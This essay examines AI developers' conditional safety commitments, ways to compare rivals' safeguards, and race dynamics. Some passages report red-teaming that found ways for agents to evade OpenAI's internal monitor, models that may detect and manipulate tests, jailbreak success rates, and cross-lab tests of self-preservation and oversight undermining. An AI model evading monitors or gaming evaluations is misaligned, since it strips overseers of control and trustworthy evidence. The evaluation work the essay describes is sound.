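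Anthropic had other options too. It considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the pause and narrowed the exception, for example by requiring the company to declare publicly that its own models were unsafe before using the exception, as METR had proposed in 2023. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised more that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. They expected both promises to burden the company relatively little.

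They expressed support but also raised several concerns. A company that pauses credibly signals that it thinks the danger is serious, and may push governments to act. They did not expect a Risk Report with the same conclusion to have that effect if the company released the model anyway. They also feared that other developers would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without copying its reports and roadmap.

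Anthropic has partly addressed two of their other criticisms. They thought it should push harder for regulation if it really believed the problem was collective, and the company has since proposed a global pause mechanism and principles for legislation. They also complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In April the company gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and in the autumn it began working with embedded evaluators. But Anthropic still decides for itself whether a competitor is careful enough to trigger its promises.

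*Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, was harsher, concluding that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment not to release AI that the company itself judged highly dangerous. OpenAI might point to its rule on sufficient safeguards, but it decides for itself what is sufficient, so the rule is arguably not a robust commitment.

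### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic changed its policy through its published procedure, and before it had a model that would have required it to either pause or break the rules, so on a narrow reading it broke no commitment. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change early, but thought it had broken promises that people relied on and had made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other.

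The best evidence for this is what employees used to say. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. That is a fair account of what he said, but a less convincing one of how readers would have understood it.

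Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. He still thought the company was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable from the start, but that it should be held to account for having made the promise. This position is more persuasive than a demand that Anthropic pause simply because it once said it would, which Mowshowitz noted essentially nobody was making.

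Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also criticised the change. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to binding ones. He asked when the company had decided that the commitments depended on a favourable environment.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that he did not think there had been a single moment of decision, but recalled that early discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. He said that the first policy and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement", including on his part. But he considered the new policy a substantial improvement, and said the early commitments had been meant to make regulation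 more likely by showing that such rules worked in practice.

In May 2025, months after that discussion began, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which it still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By then, its leaders had good reason to warn people who were relying on the promise that it might not last, even though a company can debate changing a promise without telling everyone, and Anthropic might have decided to keep this one. Anthropic followed the wording of its policy but broke the promise that many of its employees had led people to believe it was making.

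Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026, and that the new commitments still had "some heft". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, had never believed the old commitments. He could recall no case of an AI company keeping a promise to do something expensive for safety when the time came. The only partial exception he offered was that Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky's pessimism looks justified here, but his claim is too sweeping, since Anthropic did put the costly ASL-3 safeguards in place when its policy called for them.

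The dispute matters for the new promises because a conditional commitment works only if rivals believe it. Suppose Alder has promised to be careful if Birch is, and Birch values the outcomes as before, at 3 if both are careful, 1 if both are fast, and 0 if only Birch is careful. Let t be the chance, in Birch's view, that Alder will keep its word. Care is worth 3t to Birch and speed is worth 1, so Birch does better by being careful only if t is above one third. Without any promise, Birch would need to put the chance of Alder being careful above one half. A conditional promise makes cooperation easier, but it does nothing if Birch expects Alder to rewrite its policy when the time comes to keep its promise.

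Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Amodei has since said that the company held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). On November 30, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a further delay.

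## How a rival's safety effort could be measured

OpenAI may lower its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without "comparable safeguards". Anthropic promises, in some circumstances, to match its competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", and to copy a better safeguard if it can do so at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost". Neither company defines these phrases. The first refers to the measures a company has in place, the second to the danger those measures remove, and the third to the money and work that go into them.

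"Risk reduction" can mean either how much a developer's safeguards cut its risk or how low the remaining risk is. Suppose Alder's model would pose a yearly risk of 1 in 10 without safeguards and poses 1 in 1,000 with them. Birch's weaker model would pose 1 in 1,000 without safeguards and poses 1 in 10,000 with them. Alder has cut its risk a hundredfold and Birch only tenfold, yet Alder's remaining risk is ten times Birch's. Alder would already have met a promise to match Birch's reduction, but it would need another tenfold cut to match Birch's remaining risk.

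### What developers know about each other

Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, admitted that the company finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have. It also doesn't know, to a significant extent, how capable their models are, especially models still in training or used only inside the company. He gave this as a reason for not making the promises about competitors stronger. He expected that if Anthropic ever gained strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment, it would announce this and offer to show rivals privately what it could not publish. He thought that if every relevant company did the same, the promises could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom.

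Each company relies on what its rivals choose to reveal, and those rivals have reasons to mislead. If Alder has promised to delay until it is as safe as Birch, Birch gains by exaggerating its safeguards, because Alder then has to wait longer, while Alder can shorten its wait by underrating them. So a usable measure can't depend on either company's description of Birch's safeguards.

### Money, staff and computing time

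Effort is the easiest thing to quantify, but companies publish almost no figures on it. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Five returned the survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+". Z.ai described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, which another company might count as ordinary engineering. The institute also could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights.

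Computing power has similar problems as a measure. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team never received that share. Even if it had, the pledge would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew, since a fifth of the 2023 supply is 2 percent of a supply ten times as large.

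A company can also raise its reported safety budget by relabelling other spending as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could put the cost under either heading. Measuring effort by spending also rewards waste. If Alder's monitoring adds 20 percent to its computing costs and Birch does the same job for 2 percent, Alder looks ten times as committed. Rankings can also depend on whether spending is measured as a share of the budget or as a total. A developer that spends 5 percent of a $10 billion budget on safety spends $500 million, which is more than the $200 million spent by one that devotes 20 percent of a $1 billion budget to it.

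Equal effort would not produce equal risk if one model were more capable. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each spend $50 million a year on misuse safeguards, and ten attempts a year get through at each. Alder's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Birch's model is eight times as useful to an attacker, so its risk is 8 in 10,000. If every doubling of the budget halves the number of attempts that get through, Birch needs three doublings, to $400 million a year, to bring its risk down to Alder's.

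Matching rivals' safety effort is not enough for the developer with the most dangerous model. Spending figures are still useful for spotting neglect, since a frontier company with three people working on safety probably isn't safe, but they can't show that two serious programmes are equally good.

### Named safeguards

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has promised a particular safeguard. METR reviewed the twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine and security for model weights in eleven. But in a tally like this, a sentence about security counts as much as a detailed programme.

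Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made much finer distinctions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the passage it thinks they misread.

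Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24 percent. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

These scores are for written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could score well on capability thresholds set far too high to be useful, or on audits by people without the necessary expertise. They gave Amazon 74 percent for its measures against theft of model weights, because it filled almost three pages with details such as encryption standards, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI 40 percent each. The scores don't show whether Amazon's weights are harder to steal. A company with excellent security would also score badly if its document were short.

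The easiest way to do well on this measure is to write more, and companies don't always do what they write. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. In the survey for the 2026 index, Google DeepMind described its framework as fully implemented and Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, while OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". A rival can't check these answers, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

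### Tested performance

Testing gets closer to what matters, because a tester can try the same attacks on both companies' models. But small tests can mislead. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on each model, and ten get past Alder's safeguards and 15 get past Birch's. Birch's safeguards look 50 percent worse, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about four out of ten such tests. If the tester made 10,000 attempts on each model, and 100 and 150 got through, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in only about one out of 500 tests.

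Real attackers also learn. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, later attempts that use it may all succeed, so a high refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts can stop being informative. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, has measured how long its experts need to find such a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

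Hours of expert work would be a good unit for a matching commitment, since they roughly measure the effort an attacker would need. But the institute did not name the two models, so the developers' rivals could not use the comparison to decide whether they had to catch up.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did identify the developer when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. A gap that large is hard to attribute to noise. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and a Chinese developer would probably not accept its findings as the trigger for a promise.

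Government institutes have also compared models' capabilities. A matching test would need such comparisons to correct for one model being more dangerous than another. Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the American and British institutes tested it alongside earlier models, including Anthropic's. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the best of the other models solved 35 percent. However, much of the institutes' work stays private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the government institutes sometimes prefer not to publish their full findings.

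Developers have tested each other's models at least once, in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their results as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025). Each relaxed some of its usual external safeguards for the other, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at resisting attempts to extract or override their instructions, but did worse than o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. On questions designed to provoke factual errors,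 Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often.

Two competitors tested each other's models without harming each other, and both published results unflattering to themselves, which is encouraging for matching commitments. But the companies cautioned against reading the results as a strict comparison, because each knew its own models far better and had built its tests around them. Relaxing the outer safeguards was sensible for studying alignment, but it meant the tests left out some of the protections that a promise to match safeguards would cover. The tests also left out security and covered only models already on sale.

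Safety tests may cover a different version of a model from the one released, or finish after the model is already in use. Google DeepMind reported very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety evaluations and its release. OpenAI reported that outside tests of one of its models finished only after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company. A developer that knows which tests count can also train for them, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

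### Estimated residual risk

A promise to be as safe as a rival is a promise about residual risk. This risk depends on the model's capability, its safeguards and the number of people who might misuse it, so a company judged by it gets no credit for wasted money or well-written documents.

Hardly any companies publish risk estimates. In a review of the 2025 frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found no company that published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The estimates that do exist, such as Anthropic's for novel biological weapons, are very uncertain. If Alder's estimate runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 and Birch's from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, nobody can tell which company is safer.

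A developer's published risk estimate is also the easiest measure to manipulate without lying. A company can leave out an awkward threat, assume that attackers are few or incompetent, or not look very hard. A developer that investigates thoroughly may find more ways for its model to cause harm, and so report a higher risk than a careless rival. If Alder had promised to match Birch's published estimate, Birch could make that promise almost impossible to keep by publishing an unrealistically low one.

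Two companies could avoid much of this by sharing their assumptions. Suppose the same number of people will seek help with a weapon from each company's model each year, but nobody knows whether that number is 100 or 10,000. Testers find that Alder's safeguards let 1 percent through and Birch's let 2 percent through, but a successful attacker gets twice as much help from Alder's model. The number of attackers cancels out, so the two risks are equal. A comparison can therefore sometimes be reliable when neither absolute estimate is. This is an advantage of relative standards over a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000, but it disappears if attackers mostly choose whichever model is easier to misuse.

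### Combining the measures

A company that wants to match a rival's overall safety effort has to combine several measures. For example, an evaluator might score two companies, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 1 on misuse filters, monitoring and security for model weights. The importance the company gives each score can determine the result.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | 0.8 | 0.4 |
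| Monitoring | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Security for model weights | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Average with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, Birch scores higher, and Alder would have to improve before releasing its model. With the second set, Alder is comfortably ahead and can release immediately. Either set is defensible. Someone worried about amateurs making weapons would emphasise the filters, and someone worried about foreign intelligence services would emphasise security. If filters and monitoring count equally, Alder takes the lead once the weight on security falls below about 29 percent, which is only slightly less than the third it has under equal weights. A company that chooses the weights after seeing the scores can nearly always find weights that favour it.

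The choice of weights can also change the ranking of real companies. Stelling and colleagues weight their four areas equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic leads because of governance, where it scores 49 percent and OpenAI scores 35. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total instead of 25, and the other three areas split the difference equally, OpenAI would come first.

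For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven independent experts evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Each expert graded companies in the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They compared the companies with fixed standards rather than with each other. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, a company can't work out how much any one improvement would have raised its score.

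| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, overall, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, overall, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D |

Both sources put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Meta having made more explicit commitments on paper, while broader indexes also count things like safety research. That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks alone, using SaferAI's own indicators. Both companies had updated their frameworks in the meantime, so the reviewers may have been responding to new text, or they may have judged differently.

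Small changes in a grade are even less informative. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to C in July 2026 because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. Between the two editions, the institute added a new reviewer and two indicators, one of them on military uses of AI. A rival that had promised to match OpenAI's grade would have had a lower standard to meet, without any clear change in how safe OpenAI was.

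Alder could avoid deciding how much each measure counts by promising to match Birch on every one. It would then have to raise its security score from 0.3 to 0.9, and would get no credit for its better filters. If Birch made the same promise, both would end up with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. This would be expensive, but it makes sense where strength on one measure can't make up for weakness on another. Good filters, for example, don't help once a thief has the model's weights.

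### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the missing evidence is inside the companies, and until recently outsiders saw little of it. In the spring 2026 survey, OpenAI reported giving outside testers a version of its model without the usual safety training, and Google DeepMind reported switching off the relevant filters. Two companies said their longest period of continuous access before a release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the final say over what went into their model documentation about the results. The year before, Stelling and colleagues had scored all twelve developers zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

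Outside evaluators gained considerably more access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

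An earlier test shows why inside access matters. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. A rival that read only OpenAI's public documents could easily have thought its monitoring was better than it was.

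METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to compare them, but it has different access at each and owes both confidentiality. The companies could let it publish a narrow verdict, such as whether one company's protection against biological misuse is at least as strong as the other's, without explaining how either works. The public would have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters. In the survey, OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as evaluators with no financial ties to it. OpenAI did not include Apollo in that list, but did list it as having no governance ties.

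Some secrecy is justified, because a precise account of how a classifier works would help people get around it, and a detailed description of security controls would help a thief. Anthropic may also redact trade secrets and training methods from the public version of a Risk Report, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Outside reviewers may see almost everything, but the policy requires a full outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A competitor trying to match Anthropic has to work from the public version.

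Competition law is another obstacle. American and European law restricts competitors from exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as costs and launch plans, because firms can use it to collude. Safety spending and the dates of delayed models are close to that category. Jailbreak test results are probably less sensitive, which is another reason to prefer them.

The usual solution is for a third party to collect the data and publish only totals. From the 1990s until 2023, American authorities said they would not normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data among health care providers if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, so that nobody could identify an individual provider. Other industries also relied on this guidance. But anonymous averages are of little use for Anthropic's promise to match careful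 competitors, which applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. Alder could learn that five developers stop 97 percent of attacks on average without learning that one of them stops only 85 percent.

### Lessons from climate pledges

Governments have struggled with the same problem in climate policy for much longer. At a United Nations conference in Bali in 2007, they agreed that developed countries' efforts to cut emissions should be comparable, taking account of national circumstances. The European Union then promised to cut its emissions 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020 whatever others did, and 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. Much like Anthropic's present policy, this combined a fixed standard with a conditional commitment. European leaders never judged that others had met the condition,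 and the 2020 target stayed at 20 percent.

The pledges were hard to compare even with good data. The United States offered to cut about 17 percent from its 2005 level. The European target was a cut of about 14 percent from 2005, so the American offer looked more ambitious. Measured from 1990, however, the American cut was only about 4 percent, and the European cut was far larger. The choice of base year reversed the order, just as the choice of weights does for Alder and Birch.

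The economists Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto (2017), in *Comparing emissions mitigation efforts across countries*, argued that a good measure should capture the whole of a country's effort, rest on data that others can check, and work for every country. No single measure did well on all three. Emission levels are easy to check, but a country can meet its target because its economy collapsed, as Russia's did in the 1990s. Comparing emissions with what they would have been without any policy reflects effort better, but depends on a forecast. Cost reflects effort better still, but a country can score higher by choosing wasteful policies. They recommended using several measures side by side.

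Each of these has a counterpart in AI. A developer may pose little risk because its model is weak, which is good for the public but is not evidence of effort. Estimates of how much danger a company's safeguards remove depend on guessing what would happen without them. High spending may just mean inefficiency. The gap between effort and results can also be very large. *Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement* (Aldy, Pizer, Tavoni and colleagues, 2016) used four economic models to assess countries' later climate pledges and found that the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions differed between countries by a factor of around 100.

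Climate negotiators had national emissions inventories and fuel statistics to debate. AI developers have no common system for recording attacks, failures or safety spending, and would have to build one before they could debate each other's safety efforts using similar data.

### What a matching test would have to specify

Suppose Alder wants to promise to match its rivals' protection against biological misuse, and wants outsiders to be able to check whether it has kept that promise. The table shows the choices it would have to make in advance, with one possible answer to each.

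| Choice | A checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Which rivals count | A published list, which an outside evaluator updates every six months |
| Which models count | Every model that customers or more than 100 employees can use |
| What to measure | Hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak, adjusted for how much each model would help an attacker |
| Who measures it | One evaluator with the same access, time and budget at each company |
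| How to combine threats | No averaging: Alder must match its rivals on each threat separately |
| What to do about close results | Alder counts as behind unless the gap is within a stated margin of error |
| How long a result lasts | Six months, or until either company releases a more capable model |
| What happens if Alder is behind | It releases no more capable model until it has caught up |
| What happens if a rival refuses testing | Alder keeps to a fixed minimum that it has published in advance |

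Other answers would be defensible. Ten hours of expert work may not be twice as good as five, and the adjustment for capability would need its own trials. A company might also reasonably want to match the best rival on some threats and the average on others. Whichever approach it takes, the company should choose it before it knows the scores.

The last row may well matter most. Under Anthropic's current policy, the promise to match the other rivals can lapse if one rival stays silent. With a fixed minimum, Alder could not weaken its safeguards because Birch stayed silent. But if most of Alder's rivals refused testing, its commitment would depend almost entirely on the fixed minimum.

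## Whether standards tied to rivals drift downward

Promises to match rivals could push standards up or down, even if developers could measure each other's safeguards perfectly. The direction depends mainly on which rival each developer matches and how often the developer falls a little short.

### Matching the weakest, the average or the strongest

Suppose an evaluator rates three developers' safeguards from 0 (none) to 1 (as strong as anyone knows how to make them). Alder scores 0.9, Birch 0.7 and Cedar 0.4. If all three match the weakest, they end up at 0.4. If they match the average, they end up at 0.67, and if they match the strongest, at 0.9. Among real commitments, OpenAI's adjustment clause allows it to lower its safeguards almost to a careless rival's level, while Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards at similar cost would move it towards the strongest.

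Developers are unlikely to match anyone exactly, because measurements are rough and each company has a reason to round in its own favour. Suppose all three aim for the average each round but end up 5 percent below it. The first round takes them all to 0.63, which becomes the new average, and the second takes them to 0.60. After ten rounds, without ever missing the target by more than 5 percent, all three are at 0.67 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which is where Cedar began.

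The result changes if developers can raise their safeguards but never lower them. Cedar still rises to 0.63 in the first round, but Alder and Birch stay where they are, so the average rises to 0.74 and Birch has to improve in the second round. The table compares the outcomes.

| Everyone aims to match | Exact matching | 5 percent short, after ten rounds | 5 percent short, after ten rounds, increases only |
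|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest | All at 0.40 | All at 0.24 | Alder 0.90, Birch 0.70, Cedar 0.40 |
| The average | All at 0.67 | All at 0.40 | Alder 0.90, Birch 0.78, Cedar 0.78 |
| The strongest | All at 0.90 | All at 0.54 | Alder 0.90, Birch 0.86, Cedar 0.86 |

Without the rule, even a promise to match the rival with the strongest standards leads to lower standards if that rival lowers its own along with everyone else. The rule keeps standards from falling, but a promise to match the rival with the weakest standards does nothing to raise them.

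Alder could prevent most of the decline by itself. If it stays at 0.9 whatever the others do, and Birch and Cedar keep falling 5 percent short of the three-company average, they settle at 0.78, the same level as under the increases-only rule. So a single developer with a fixed standard can limit how far developers with relative standards fall. If it gives up that fixed standard, the decline resumes. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore matters for its effect on other developers' standards, apart from any danger from Anthropic's own models.

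Under an increases-only rule, a company could never drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless, and it might avoid trying an expensive one for fear of being stuck with it. Like a fixed list of safeguards, the rule also wouldn't stop risk from rising as models improved.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a decade before the first safety framework, offers one explanation for why developers would keep falling short. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

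A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

The three researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or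 zero if µ is at least en.

The other cases need longer formulas. The table gives the chance of disaster under all of them when µ is 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

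More information also tends to raise the risk, which the researchers found surprising. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.9, while a leader ahead by only 0.3 chooses 0.3, because a higher level would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it.

That complicates matching commitments, which need information about rivals. But the harmful information in the model is about ability. An evaluator could tell Alder how strong Birch's safeguards are without revealing how soon Birch will finish its next AI system. Information about safeguards and ability is hard to separate completely, though, because a fair comparison of safeguards has to account for how capable each system is.

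The model leaves out a lot. Its teams can't make promises, no government can intervene, and safety always slows a team down. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in reality a company in third place could too. The model also has a single prize, while real developers sell competing AI systems at the same time and get another chance a few months later. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams each cutting safety a little in response to the others until they reach equilibrium. Frontier developers may be tempted to do the same, but the percentages in the table are not forecasts for them.

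### How people match each other in experiments

People also do less than those around them when there is no race to win. Economists study this with public goods games, in which each player can keep money or put it into a project that benefits everyone. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports one played by 140 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens. Every token a student put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 in total but the student got back only 0.4. Each student ended up with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and 20 if nobody gave anything.

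In one part of the experiment, the students filled in a table with how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. In the other, they played ten rounds in groups that the researchers reshuffled each time, and guessed beforehand what the others would give. The researchers reversed the order of the two parts in half of the sessions, which made no significant difference to the tables.

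About 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23 percent gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. An earlier experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, found a similar mix, with half of participants cooperating conditionally and about a third giving nothing.

In the average table, a student gave about one token when the others gave nothing, and only about 0.43 more for every extra token the others gave. Suppose everyone in a group starts by giving 8 tokens, then follows this table and expects the others to repeat what they gave last time. Contributions then fall to 4.4 tokens, 2.8 and 2.1, and level off at about 1.7.

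The real students also started by contributing about 8 tokens, and contributions fell in all six sessions, by about 0.6 tokens a round. The decline was slower than in the calculation because they changed their expectations gradually and gave somewhat more than their tables implied.

To find out what caused the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game with different kinds of players. When the simulated players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8, even though they formed their expectations the same way the real students had. When all the players were identical and followed the average table, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory, except in the last few rounds. So cooperation can collapse even in a group with no purely selfish members if its members only partly match each other's contributions, though selfish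 members speed up the collapse.

The students' shortfall was much larger than the 5 percent in the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, but cooperating was also harder for them because they were anonymous, could not talk, and rarely met the same group twice. The researchers list communication, punishment, rewards, and taxes and subsidies among the ways to sustain cooperation. AI developers can talk to each other, deal with the same few rivals for years, and answer to customers, employees and governments. On the other hand, the students learned exactly how much their group had given after every round, and no developer has such exact information about its rivals. The game was also a prisoner's dilemma, and if developers are in an assurance game, they have less reason to undercut each other.

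### Clean factories and copied hips

American regulators have decades of experience with standards based on what other firms do. These standards have mostly improved practice in air pollution control, but they have also let some dangerous medical devices onto the market.

Since 1990, the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits on toxic pollutants on the best plants in each industry. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 percent already achieve. In an industry of 100 similar plants, if the cleanest 12 emit 5 tonnes a year on average, the rest generally have three years to get down to 5 tonnes. The agency can't choose a weaker limit, even if the improvements would be expensive. New plants have to match the best-controlled similar plant.

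Congress chose this approach after a fixed standard had produced few regulations. The earlier law told the agency to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The agency struggled to decide what that meant for chemicals that might have no safe dose, and in 20 years it regulated only seven pollutants. Congress then listed 189 and told the agency to start from what the best plants were already doing. By the agency's estimate, emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by about two thirds between 1990 and 2014, though cleaner vehicles, which come under other rules, account for part of that.

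The standard moves upward because it is based on the cleanest plants and because the agency writes the result into a regulation as a number, so the limit stays the same even if those plants later become dirtier. Congress also kept a fixed test as a second step. Within eight years of setting a limit, the agency must review the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the agency must consider whether the public has an ample margin of safety.

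The method would be hard to copy for AI because there are few frontier developers. Twelve percent of five companies is less than one company. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the law averages the best five, but in an industry of five that is the average of everyone. Alder, Birch and Cedar would get a limit of 0.67, not 0.90. Each leader in a small industry also has a strong influence on the limit, and so has a reason not to improve too much before the regulator calculates it. Pollution is also easier to measure than safeguards, and upgrading a factory does not make it ten times as dangerous, as upgrading an AI model could.

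Medical devices show how a safety standard based on comparison can go wrong. Since 1976, companies have been able to sell most moderately risky devices in the United States without proving in a clinical trial that they are safe, if they show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. That device may have reached the market by comparison with an older one, and so on back to devices from before 1976 that the FDA had never reviewed for safety.

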